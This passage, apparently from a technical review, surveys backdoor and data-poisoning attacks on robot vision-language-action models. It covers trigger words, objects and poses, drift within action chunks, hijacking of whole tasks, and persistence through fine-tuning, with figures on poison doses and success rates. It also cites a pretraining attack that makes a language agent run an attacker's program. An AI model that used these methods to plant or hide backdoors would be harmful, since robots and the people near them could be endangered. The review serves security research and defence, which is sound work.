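The trigger word in *DropVLA* became less reliable as the share of poisoned data fell. At 0.31%, the mean across three runs was 31.17% with a standard deviation of 53 points, which fits one run at about 92% and two near zero. The backdoor seems to have formed almost fully in one run and hardly at all in the others, so an attacker with a single poisoned episode could not have counted on it forming in a given training run.

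Words work well as triggers when more of the data is poisoned. *AttackVLA* tested the same attack on three models with 4% of the data poisoned. The arm stayed in a static state in 94.9% of attempts with the word and 88.3% with the dot. Xu and colleagues used a different measure, but the 100% they measured with 5% poisoned is compatible with this result.

In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (July 2026), Bühler and Schutera tested a trigger word on a real robot. They fine-tuned SmolVLA to make an SO-101, a low-cost hobbyist arm, pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. The training set had 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones, which they made from clean episodes without recording new ones. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction contained the trigger word, and every action was replaced by the same fixed arm position.

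With three poisoned episodes, the arm never completed the task when the instruction contained the word, and moved to the fixed position instead. In training, the word appeared only at the front of the instruction, but it worked equally well in the middle or at the end. Without the word, the success rate stayed near 50%, about the same as the unpoisoned model's.

| Poisoned episodes | Success with the trigger word (90 attempts) |
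|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% |
| 1 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0% |

In the top row, the strange word alone cut the unpoisoned model's success from about 50% to 27.8%, so the poison accounts for only part of the drops in the rows below.

The result for one poisoned episode is the hardest to interpret. Bühler and Schutera also scored how closely each model's predicted movements matched recorded ones, from 0 to 1. The score stayed at 0.94 with one poisoned episode but fell to 0.17 with three. So with one, the arm missed even though it still moved much as usual, and the model had not learned the fixed position. The poison may have made the model more sensitive to an unfamiliar word, but each condition had only one trained model, so part of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

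The result for three episodes is much firmer, because the arm did what the poisoned data had taught it. The claim that normal performance survived is weaker, because each model made only 30 attempts without the word, and 15 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 67%.

### Sending the robot to a different goal

Making a robot do a different job is more complex than making it open its gripper or freeze, because it takes a whole series of movements that must stay on course. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with data alone in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. Their attack, GoBA, uses an object in the scene as the trigger. When a box with a toxic-material label is on the table, the arm is meant to ignore its instruction, pick up the box and place it on the right-hand side.

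In the main tests, 10% of the demonstrations were poisoned, and people recorded these by steering the simulated arm. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, π0 reached the attacker's goal in 97.0% of triggered attempts and OpenVLA in 58.4%, and neither lost notable performance without the trigger box. OpenVLA rarely ignored the trigger, but in roughly a third or more of its attempts on each suite, it touched the box and failed to finish the attacker's task. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer, because it may be better at the attacker's task.

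The number of poisoned demonstrations an attacker needs also depends on the trigger object. With the same share of poisoned demonstrations, OpenVLA reached the attacker's goal in 77.3% of attempts when the trigger was a plain white packet, but in 25.6% when it was a knife, which is hard to grasp.

Zhou and colleagues then reduced the poison.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned demonstrations | Attacker's goal reached | Instructed task failed | Success without trigger |
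|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Several per task | 84.9% | 100% | 88.6% |
| 2% | One per task | 66.5% | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 1% | One each in half the tasks | 22.9% | 56.9% | 91.2% |

The sharp drop between 2% and 1% occurred because, at 1%, only the tasks that contained a poisoned demonstration responded to the trigger. The failure rates fit this explanation. If half the tasks failed 99.6% of the time and the other half failed at the normal rate of 8.8%, the average would be 54.2%, close to the measured 56.9%. One demonstration was enough to disrupt its own task almost every time, but it had little effect on the others. The single episode in *DropVLA* worked across ten tasks, probably because "open the gripper" is the same command in all of them.

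*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* re-created GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT and found that the attack depended less on coverage. It replaced five of 500 demonstrations, from five of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial. The trigger made the robot fail its instructed task in 93.6% of attempts, but the robot reached the attacker's goal in only 7.6%. With BackdoorVLA, another attack that redirects the robot, it failed the instructed task in 87.4% of attempts and reached the attacker's goal in 14.8%.

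After training on five poisoned demonstrations, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object but often failed to finish the task. With GoBA, the most attempts failed between lifting the object and releasing it, where the share still on track fell by about 50 percentage points.

With the same five demonstrations, a stronger attacker was much more effective. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* assumes that the attacker has full access to the model and controls its fine-tuning. The attacker adjusts the trigger object's appearance, size and position to suit the model, and keeps the updates from clean and poisoned data separate during training. The robot reached the attacker's goal in 86.4% of triggered attempts and completed 95.2% of its normal tasks when the trigger was absent.

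Most of the improvement came from adjusting the trigger object. The attack reached its goal in only 20.4% of attempts with the original object and the full training method, compared with 68.8% with the adjusted object and ordinary training. Adjusting the object requires the model's parameters, which anyone can download for an open base model. However, the study did not test an attacker who adjusts the object on a public copy and then contributes only data, so it does not show what a stranger could do by uploading five files.

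The attack also worked on a physical arm running π0.5, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones in each of four tasks. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered attempts and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the trigger, it completed its instructed task in 48 of 80 attempts, compared with 50 of 80 for a clean model.

### Does the number or the share matter?

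The table lists the smallest doses that had a clear effect, along with the baseline that failed. The results in the "With trigger" column are different kinds of measurements, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Attacker | Model | Poison | With trigger | Success without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* baseline | Adds data | OpenVLA | Not stated | No tasks completed | 0% |
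| Xu and colleagues | Data only | OpenVLA | About 1 of 432 | Gripper opened in 98.67% | 99.17% of the clean model's rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Data only | OpenVLA and π0 in main tests | One per task (2%) | Attacker's goal reached in 66.5% | 90.1% |
| Bühler and Schutera | Data only | SmolVLA, real arm | 3 beside 320 clean | No tasks completed | About 50% |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Controls training | OpenVLA-OFT | 5 of 500 | Attacker's goal reached in 86.4% | 95.2% |

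All the successful attacks in the table used small clean datasets. When the researchers varied the number of poisoned demonstrations, they kept the amount of clean data fixed, so the poisoned share of the dataset rose and fell with the number. The results therefore cannot show whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned demonstrations or a certain share.

Whether an attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned episodes makes a big difference in a large dataset. The community data behind SmolVLA contains about 22,900 episodes. Bühler and Schutera project that matching the roughly 1% share in the Lego experiment would take about 230 poisoned episodes, but three might be enough if the attack depends on the number instead.

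For language models, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text, with larger models getting proportionally more. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed. Bühler and Schutera cite the figure as 250. Because the clean data grew about 43-fold, the poisoned share needed fell by about the same factor. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

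One reason to expect this is that the model may see each poisoned example equally often in a small dataset and a large one. If training draws $K$ examples at random from a dataset of $N$, of which $n$ are poisoned, the expected number of poisoned draws is

$$K \times \frac{n}{N}.$$

If a developer makes one pass through the data, $K = N$ and the model trains on $n$ poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset. When the number of training steps is fixed instead, $K$ stays constant, so with ten times as much clean data the model trains on poisoned examples a tenth as many times. The number of poisoned demonstrations needed to backdoor a VLA may therefore depend partly on how long developers train.

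GoBA's results suggest a third possibility, that each task needs its own poisoned demonstration. The required number would then grow with the number of different tasks, not with the amount of data. A dataset with 1,000 tasks might need 1,000 poisoned demonstrations, whether it had 20 clean recordings of each task or 200. The re-created attack on OpenVLA-OFT is evidence against this for simple disruption, since its effect spread well beyond the poisoned tasks.

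Nobody has tested this for VLAs at large scale. The poisoning experiments here each used a few hundred clean demonstrations, while OpenVLA's base model was trained on 970,000. A suitable experiment would keep the five poisoned demonstrations and the number of passes through the data fixed while increasing the clean demonstrations from 500 to 5,000 and then 50,000.

Dataset maintainers could also use the answer to decide how many episodes to check. Suppose a maintainer watches a random tenth of the episodes and recognises any poisoned one on sight. If 230 episodes are poisoned, the maintainer is practically certain to find at least one. If only three are, the chance is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%.

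Automatic screening could cover every episode, but it has been tested on data with a much larger share of poisoned demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues grouped demonstrations by where the arm finished and discarded the smaller group. This separated clean from poisoned demonstrations perfectly when the attacker's task ended in a different place, but failed when the arm put the wrong object into the usual basket. Judging by the published percentages, about 10 of the 57 demonstrations in this test (17.5%) were poisoned, whereas *DropVLA* used a single poisoned episode among 432.

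## How do backdoors use the robot's own position and movement?

Unlike an image classifier's mistake, a robot's mistake affects its next input, because every movement changes what the camera sees. An attacker can exploit this by adding errors that are too small to matter individually but build up as the arm moves. Many VLAs also take the arm's joint angles as input, so the arm's pose can serve as a trigger.

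### How errors build up

*State Backdoor* writes the control loop as a pair of equations, which in this report's symbols are

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(I_t,\ l,\ s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t,\ a_t).$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ computes the action $a_t$ from the image $I_t$, the instruction $l$ and the robot's state $s_t$ (its joint angles). The physics of the arm and its surroundings, $F$, turn the current state and action into the next state. That state changes the next image, and so the next action.

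The feedback loop can shrink or enlarge an error. If the gripper is slightly to the left of a cup, the next image shows the gap and the model can steer right. *Inject Once Survive Later* cites this feedback as a reason why backdoor methods from image captioning work poorly on robots, since it can dilute or cancel a trigger's effect. But demonstrations mostly show an arm that is on course, so once the arm strays far enough, the images are unlike any in the training data and the model's next action may take the arm further away.

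Suppose a trigger pushes the gripper 2 mm to the left with every action, and the model corrects half of the existing displacement each time it sees a new image (both figures are invented). The displacement then follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + \delta,$$

with $c = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$ mm. It goes from 2 mm to 3 mm to 3.5 mm and levels off at $\delta/c = 4$ mm, which a gripper closing around a cup can usually tolerate. Without correction, $c$ is zero and the displacement grows by 2 mm per action for as long as the trigger has an effect.

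The failure can also come long after the error. A robot that grips a cup too close to the rim may lift it without trouble, then drop it a hundred steps later when the wrist turns. Someone reviewing the video will probably look for the cause around the moment of the drop, when the trigger may no longer be in view.

### Drift within an action chunk

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, which appeared in the Findings of the ACL in July, attack the robot while it cannot correct itself. During an action chunk, the robot does not look again. Many VLAs also express each action as a movement from the current position, so every offset adds to the ones before it. If the $i$-th of $K$ actions is off by $\delta_i$, the arm ends the chunk displaced by

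$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i.$$

An offset of 2 mm on each of eight actions puts the gripper $8 \times 2 = 16$ mm from where it should be before the next image reaches the model. Xu, Shang and colleagues give the example of a 1 mm offset over a chunk of 50 actions, which comes to 5 cm. The offsets would not add up if the model gave absolute positions, because each position, including the last, would be off by only 2 mm.

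The next image reveals the displacement, but by then the gripper may already have closed on empty air or knocked the cup over. *SilentDrift* therefore targets the final approach to the object, when a small miss matters most and little time is left to recover.

The attacker can only contribute data. One poisoned demonstration per task, under 2% of the total, taught the model to drift when a small coloured dot appears in the camera image. The tests covered the four LIBERO suites and two models, π0 and VLA-Adapter, which has half a billion parameters. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the relative fall in the backdoored model's success when the trigger appears,

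$$\text{ASR} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{trig}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

| Model | Success before the attack | Success after it, no trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

By this formula, the backdoored VLA-Adapter still completed about 6.5% of its tasks with the dot in view.

Two further tests support the claim that accumulation causes the failures. The ASR rose substantially when the chunk size went from one action to four, and it kept rising with longer chunks before levelling off. The levelling off is unsurprising, because once the drift is large enough for the gripper to miss the object, more drift doesn't change the outcome. The ASR was low when the dot appeared only once the gripper was almost touching the object, since too few actions remained for the drift to build up.

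The variation in ASR between suites is harder to explain. Xu, Shang and colleagues suggest that complex tasks give the robot more opportunities to recover, citing the lower ASR on LIBERO-Goal (88.7% for VLA-Adapter, against 97.1% on LIBERO-Object). But the long tasks have the most steps in which to recover, and their ASR was 91.4%, higher than on LIBERO-Goal.

Blending overlapping chunks, which some robots do to smooth their movements, would not average the drift away. Eight independent random errors of 2 mm typically average about 0.7 mm, but eight 2 mm offsets in the same direction average 2 mm. However, blending requires a new image at every step, which gives the model chances to correct itself. The paper's calculation leaves these chances out.

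All of these results come from simulation, where software can add the dot at the right moment. With a real robot, an attacker might leave the trigger in view, because the attack success rate was similar when the dot appeared much earlier or stayed for the whole rollout. Whether the drift would survive the imprecision of a physical arm is unknown.

### Errors that begin in the action decoder

A π0 model's action expert turns random numbers into an action chunk over ten steps, and an error can enter during these steps, before the arm moves. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, plants a backdoor early in this process.

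During training, the network sees mixtures of noise $\varepsilon$ and a demonstrated chunk $A$,

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A,$$

where $\tau = 0$ is pure noise and $\tau = 1$ is the finished chunk. It learns the direction from noise to chunk, $A - \varepsilon$. The attacker, who has full access to the model and its training, adds a loss that points the network toward a different chunk when the trigger is present, but only at small values of $\tau$. An and colleagues argue that the remaining steps amplify this initial error.

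It is not obvious that they would. If only one chunk $A$ is correct, the direction the network should learn at any later point is

$$\frac{A - A^\tau}{1-\tau},$$

which leads from wherever the half-finished chunk is to the right answer. Later steps that still worked normally would therefore cancel the error. The early push may instead select among several plausible movements, or the extra training may have altered the later steps as well. The attack works either way, but its success rates do not show which explanation is right.

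One version of the attack sends the arm to a fixed pose. Another adds a constant offset to the correct movement, so the arm narrowly misses. The trigger can be the state of an ordinary object, such as a cup standing upside down. With that trigger and the offset, π0 failed 64.4% of the long tasks, 73.1% of LIBERO-Object, 91.1% of LIBERO-Spatial and all of LIBERO-Goal. Without the trigger, its success rate fell at most 2.4 points below the clean model's. On LIBERO-Goal, the failure rate was about 10% when the cup stood upright or lay on its side, so a tester could have the right cup on the table and still miss the backdoor.

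The offset is also harder to detect than the fixed pose. An and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any movement ending more than 10 cm from the target. It cut the fixed-pose attack's success rate from 100% to 17.8%, but the offset attack still succeeded 82.2% of the time because the arm usually ended up close to the target. A defence based on position has to detect misses of a few centimetres, which models without a backdoor also make.

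### The starting pose as a trigger

In *State Backdoor* (January 2026), the trigger is a particular set of joint angles at the start of the task. The attacker adds no object, and the pose differs only slightly from a normal one, so the trigger is harder to notice than a visible one such as an upside-down cup on the table.

The attacker has to contribute poisoned demonstrations that begin in the trigger pose, which requires no knowledge of the model, and later get the arm into that pose. *State Backdoor* suggests that a maintenance technician could pose the arm, since technicians already move the joints during calibration. This is much harder to arrange than uploading a file, but a technician would attract little suspicion.

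The control loop probably explains why the whole task fails even though the arm leaves the trigger pose as soon as it moves. Every movement in the poisoned demonstrations is the opposite of the normal one, so the first wrong actions carry the arm into positions that are rare in clean demonstrations. The poisoned demonstrations are then the closest match to the model's input, so the model continues to follow them.

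The researchers tested the attack on an SO-101, the same low-cost arm that Bühler and Schutera used. The five tasks were placing a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. Each had 100 recorded demonstrations, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. The five models were SmolVLA, π0, OpenVLA and two lighter imitation-learning models, ACT and Diffusion Policy.

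ASR in this study is the share of triggered attempts that fail for any reason. It ranged from 89.5% to 98.3% and exceeded 90% in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Success without the trigger fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. Two earlier attacks with visible triggers had much lower ASRs on the same arm, from 36% to 76%. *State Backdoor* attributes this to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which alter how an object looks but not what the joint sensors measure.

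In the LIBERO simulator, where lighting and viewpoint hardly vary, the advantage largely disappeared. The starting pose gave an ASR of 82% to 90% in most settings, roughly the same as the visible triggers. On the long tasks, the ASR was only 45.7% for ACT and 43.2% for Diffusion Policy. The backdoored models failed 51.7% and 53.9% of those tasks without the trigger, so if the ASR counts every failure, the models failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it. Either the attack had no effect there or the paper calculated the ASR in some other way.

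The pose trigger worked on OpenVLA in 92.1% to 95.4% of attempts, even though the standard model takes only an image and an instruction. Either the researchers gave the model the joint angles as an extra input, or it recognised the pose from the picture of the arm. If it recognised the pose from the picture, the trigger is in the image, but a person would see only a robot arm waiting to start.

Compressing the camera images to half quality left the ASR at 86% and markedly reduced normal performance. But any robot controller can read joint angles, so the owner has a defense that isn't available against visible triggers. A program could move the arm to a known starting pose before each task, or refuse to start from any other. This should block the attack as long as the technician cannot also change the program or recalibrate the sensors so that the wrong pose registers as the right one, though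 *State Backdoor* does not test it.

### Marking datasets with a backdoor

The same mechanism could have a legitimate use in helping owners of published robot demonstrations, which are expensive to record, find out who has trained on them. *State Backdoor* proposes adding a secret starting pose, paired with a predefined behaviour, to some of the episodes. To check a suspect model, the owner puts the robot into a series of candidate poses and ranks the poses by how closely the robot's response matches that behaviour.

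In tests on the five SO-101 datasets, the true pose ranked first in 97.3% of checks on average and in the top ten in 99.7%. The mark survived light fine-tuning but faded as fine-tuning continued, so a missing mark does not prove that a developer never used the data.

An owner who marks a dataset this way puts a backdoor into every model trained on it. The predefined behaviour would therefore have to be harmless, such as a small wave of the gripper, and anyone who learned the pose could trigger it. Marking would also complicate screening, because a scanner could not easily tell the mark from an attack.

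### Taking over a whole task

The attacks described so far in this section only make the robot fail. *AttackVLA* introduced BackdoorVLA, which is meant to make the robot carry out a different task from beginning to end. The trigger combines an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. Each poisoned demonstration pairs this trigger with a complete recording of the attacker's task, chosen at random from the same benchmark.

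With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, the robot completed the attacker's sequence in 58.4% of triggered attempts, averaged over three models and the four LIBERO suites. The table compares this with the rate for BadVLA, which the same study tested with a block of pixels as the trigger.

| Model | BackdoorVLA: attacker's sequence completed | The same, long tasks only | BadVLA: instructed task failed |
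|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.4% | 19.2% | 100% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.6% | 21.0% | 99.5% |
| π0-FAST | 48.2% | 44.0% | 98.8% |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Its 48.2% is uncertain, since a second test at the same poisoning rate gave 43.2%.

The comparison makes BadVLA look somewhat better than it is, because its score includes tasks the model would have failed anyway, as Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. SpatialVLA models with BackdoorVLA, for example, failed 81% of the long tasks even when no trigger was present.

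Even so, most of the gap is real, because the attacks have different goals. A backdoor can make a task fail by spoiling only one stage of it. To complete another task, the robot has to get every stage right. If a task has five stages and the model manages each one 90% of the time, it finishes $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of its attempts. Accumulated error helps an attacker who only wants a failure, but it hinders one who wants another task completed, because a drift of 16 mm can make the gripper miss the attacker's chosen cup as easily as the owner's.

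*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* found this pattern when it re-created BackdoorVLA with 1% of the data poisoned. Across four models, the trigger made the robot fail its instructed task in about 78% of attempts, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 15.5%. On OpenVLA-OFT, many attempts failed at the last step of the attack. The share still on track fell by 45 percentage points between the robot releasing the object and the object standing stably in place. With the study's own method, which requires full access to the model and its training, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of attempts, so sustained control is difficult but possible.

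BackdoorVLA succeeded least often on long tasks, at 28.1% on average. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of these tasks and the small number of demonstrations for each, which leaves too few poisoned examples to cover them. Their tests on OpenVLA fit this explanation. Raising the poisoned share from 2% to 10% increased success on the long tasks from 7.8% to 49.4%, while the average for the other three suites rose only from 78.8% to 84.5%.

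The model's ability to complete long tasks also limits the attack's success. SpatialVLA completed the attacker's long sequences about as often (21%) as its normal long tasks (19%), so the backdoor itself accounted for little of the failure. OpenVLA, however, completed 76.6% of its normal long tasks but only 19.2% of the attacker's.

The two-part trigger worked less often than the phrase alone. The phrase alone led to the attacker's sequence in 66.7% of attempts, the object alone in 46.2%, and both together in 58.4%. *AttackVLA* suggests that the phrase and the object interfere with each other during training.

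Li, Zhao and colleagues also tried the attack on a Franka arm, a seven-jointed research robot, running π0-FAST. The robot's normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained two backdoored models, one to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin and one to put it on the plate, with a blue cube and a phrase as the trigger. Over 200 trials, the robot completed the attacker's sequence 50% of the time on average, and without the trigger it completed its normal task 60% of the time. The tasks differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the robot's ordinary errors caused many of the attack's failures.

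### Choosing how the robot fails

An attacker may not need a whole sequence to do specific harm. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to make one of four mistakes, each linked to its own ordinary-sounding phrase in the instruction. The gripper closes too early, closes beside the object, lets go too early, or lets go in the wrong place.

Their score checks where the gripper is when it first closes or opens. With $d$ as its displacement from the target at that moment and $\Delta$ as the displacement the attacker chose, the attack succeeds if

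$$\lVert d - \Delta \rVert_1 < \gamma,$$

meaning that the differences along the three axes add up to less than a fixed tolerance $\gamma$. This is stricter than counting failures, because an arm that misses in the wrong direction does not count.

Success rates were nevertheless far higher than BackdoorVLA's. In LIBERO, they ranged from 87.2% to 99.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 81.0% to 98.6% for π0.5. On a physical arm that handled an eggplant and a cup, they ranged from 93.3% to 100%, with 30 attempts per condition. This is probably because the robot performs its instructed task normally until the critical moment, so the attacker relies on skills the model already has. In one poisoned demonstration, only 23 actions differed from the original.

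But such a short deviation is harder to teach. The phrase is present throughout the task but matters only for an instant, so a model can do well in training by ignoring it. When OpenVLA-OFT was trained on poisoned data alone, the early release worked in less than 2% of attempts on every suite. Liu, Lin and colleagues solved this by changing the training loss, which an attacker who can only poison the data cannot do. With π0.5, however, poisoned data alone produced the chosen mistakes in 80.4% to 100% of attempts, possibly because its separate action expert can more easily learn two distinct patterns of movement.

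## At which stages can a backdoor enter, and does later clean training remove it?

A backdoor can enter a VLA at any stage of training, or afterwards through a change to the stored parameters. Researchers have planted working backdoors through fine-tuning data, the base model and a dishonest fine-tuning service. There is much less evidence for synthetic demonstrations, and no VLA experiment has tested web data. Later clean training greatly weakens some backdoors but barely affects others, depending largely on which part of the network holds them.

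| Stage | Who could interfere | Experiment on a VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining | Anyone whose pages a crawler collects, or the publisher of a vision encoder or language backbone | None |
| Robot demonstrations | Anyone who uploads or sells demonstrations | Yes, in small fine-tuning datasets |
| Synthetic demonstrations | A seller of the recordings used to generate them | Generated videos only, with no VLA trained on them |
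| Base model | Its publisher, or someone who uploads an altered copy | Yes, followed by clean fine-tuning |
| Outsourced fine-tuning | The service | Yes, with conflicting results on persistence |
| Stored parameters | Someone who can alter them after training | Yes, in simulation |

### Web pretraining

An attacker could publish poisoned web pages and wait for a crawler to collect them as training data for a vision encoder or language backbone. The backdoor would have to survive training on demonstrations and then the user's fine-tuning, and still change the robot's movements. The closest evidence that this could happen comes from language models.

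In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned 0.1% of it. They then trained each model for three more rounds, using only clean data, to be an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic".

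Attack success rate (ASR) in this study is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. For the largest model, ASR was 92.0% after the first round of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It was low before the first round because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and learning that format exposed the backdoor.

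This score favors the attacker because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. If each attempt had an 8% chance of producing it, $1 - 0.92^{32}$, or about 93%, of the prompts would count as successes. The ASR also depended on the trigger and the model's size. It was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

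Other results for language models are mixed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated an earlier pretraining attack. In the earlier work, the attack often persisted through later training, in one case with only 0.001% of the data poisoned. Souly and colleagues did not test persistence through realistic later training, but their results suggest that enough clean training may remove some backdoors.

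These agents also differ greatly from a robot because their later training still consists of text. The attacker's command is text too, so a poisoned document can contain it word for word. A web page is unlikely to contain the joint movements of a particular arm, so a backdoor from the web would probably have to work indirectly, for example by making the model misread the instruction or misrepresent the scene when the trigger appears.

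There is some evidence for this indirect route when the attacker corrupts the vision encoder itself. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) altered an encoder so that vision-language models built on it gave false descriptions of images containing the trigger, with an attack success rate over 99%. Their attacker publishes a corrupted encoder, which takes far more control than posting images on the web, and their models produce text rather than robot actions. But VLAs also reuse encoders (OpenVLA uses pretrained SigLIP and DINOv2), so a corrupted encoder could end up in many robots.

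### Robot demonstrations

An attacker may need only an account on a dataset-hosting platform to poison the demonstrations. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes Hugging Face's open-source software for robot learning, reports thousands of community datasets with hundreds of thousands of episodes, and hundreds of models. Bühler and Schutera, who disabled a robot on command with three poisoned episodes, point out that nothing guarantees that contributors are trustworthy.

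The data-only attacks described earlier poison the small datasets used to fine-tune VLAs. Their main tests come directly after this fine-tuning, so they do not show whether later clean training would remove the backdoor. Bühler and Schutera, for example, trained SmolVLA on clean episodes for 100,000 steps, then added poisoned data for another 40,000.

A stranger who uploads poisoned episodes to a community collection may reach the model much earlier, when a developer trains a base model on that collection. The user's clean fine-tuning then comes after the poisoning. According to *State Backdoor*, its attack through the arm's starting pose also applies when someone trains a VLA from scratch on published datasets, but the paper studies fine-tuning. The secret dataset mark described earlier faded as fine-tuning continued, which hints that later training may weaken a backdoor. It is unknown whether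 a backdoor from a few poisoned episodes would survive both dilution in a large collection and later clean training.

### Synthetic demonstrations

Recording demonstrations is expensive, so developers have begun to generate some with world models, networks that predict how a scene will change. A text-conditioned world model takes a few video frames and a task description, such as "pick up the toy train", and generates a video of a robot doing the task. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, estimates the action that produced each movement in the video. The frames and actions together make a synthetic demonstration.

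An action-conditioned world model takes a camera frame and an action and predicts the next frame. Developers can train a robot's control program inside it, much as they would in a simulator.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, June 2026) describes a hypothetical dishonest company that sells recorded demonstrations. The recordings show a robot working safely, and a VLA trained directly on them would be safe too. But the company has made faint changes to the video frames, which have no effect until the buyer feeds the frames into a world model, which then generates dangerous demonstrations. The attack assumes that the company knows the buyer's world model in full. That is a strong assumption, but the best world models cost so much to train that many buyers will probably use a public one.

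Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model from Nvidia. In one scene, the user asks for a video of the robot putting a toy in a gift box, but the altered frames lead the model to show it putting in a bomb. The tests covered nine dangerous objects, including the bomb, a fork on a plate meant for the microwave, and a cereal box on a stove. The researchers generated 20 videos for each object in each attack setting and checked them by eye. The table gives the share of videos that showed the dangerous action, averaged over the nine objects.

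| Camera position | Attack, vague request | Attack, specific request | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from the world model's training data | 41.7% | 26.1% | 1.1% |
| Same as in the training data | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

The results varied a lot by object. With the unfamiliar camera position and a vague request, the gun went into the gift box in every video, but the oil went onto the stove in only 5%. A buyer can lower the risk by describing the object precisely ("the blue and red toy train"). But the seller chooses the scene and camera position when recording, and can pick ones the world model handles badly.

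Rathbun and colleagues call this a proof of concept for VLAs because they did not train a VLA on the videos. In some videos, the robot grasped objects in impossible ways or objects appeared from nowhere, and the inverse dynamics model could not estimate actions well enough in the new scenes. The same flaws would spoil synthetic data made without a backdoor, so the attack will become practical only when generating training data this way does.

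The researchers did achieve a full backdoor with an action-conditioned world model, but in a small control program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They altered 5% of the starting frames so that, when the trigger was in view, the world model's predictions broke down unless the program chose one particular action. The program learned to choose that action, and in a simple simulated task it moved into the bottom right corner when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it reached its goal as well as programs trained on unaltered frames.

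A buyer who watches only the purchased recordings would find nothing dangerous in them. Checking the generated videos makes more sense because a bomb in a gift box is easy to see, but a person could not watch all of a very large synthetic dataset. Rathbun and colleagues tried simple versions of automatic filters, which were unreliable or completely ineffective.

### The base model

A backdoor in a base model has to survive the user's fine-tuning, whether the publisher planted it or someone else uploaded an altered copy. Chen and colleagues also mention attackers who share compromised LoRA weights on open platforms.

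Clean fine-tuning gives the model no direct reason to unlearn a backdoor. The trigger never appears in the user's demonstrations, so the loss is the same whether or not the model would misbehave when it does. The backdoor can weaken only as a side effect of learning something else. Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $g_{\text{backdoor}}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works reliably. With plain gradient descent and a small step size $\eta$, one step of clean training changes the backdoor loss by about

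$$\Delta L_{\text{backdoor}} \approx -\eta \sum_m g_{\text{clean},m} \cdot g_{\text{backdoor},m},$$

where the sum runs over the modules of the network. If the two gradients oppose each other in some module, that module's term raises the backdoor loss and the backdoor weakens. If clean training hardly moves a module, its term is close to zero and whatever the attacker stored there stays.

The conflict that can make a backdoor hard to plant therefore also helps clean training remove it. By the same reasoning, a backdoor should survive clean training if it is confined to parameters that normal tasks rarely use, as in one version of Chen and colleagues' attack.

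*Inject Once Survive Later*, from February 2026, builds an attack called INFUSE on this weakness. The researchers fine-tuned a clean OpenVLA-OFT on the four LIBERO suites and on recordings from a real arm, then measured how much each module had changed. The simplest of their three measures is the average change per parameter. For a module with $N$ parameters, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\left|\theta_p^{\text{after}} - \theta_p^{\text{before}}\right|.$$

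The second measure gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the loss, because a small change to one of these can matter more than a large change elsewhere. The third is how far each module's activations shifted between the model before fine-tuning and the model after it, given the same inputs. The researchers then put the three measures on a common scale and averaged them.

The vision encoder, the projector and the language backbone had changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head (this model's action decoder) and the small module that reads the joint angles. This is probably because a new task requires different movements but mostly the same ability to recognize objects and interpret instructions.

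INFUSE plants the backdoor in the stable modules while keeping the rest frozen. The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a blue mug. To simulate a user, the researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations. They calculated ASR with the same formula as *BadVLA*. All figures in the table were measured after the clean fine-tuning and averaged over the tasks in each test.

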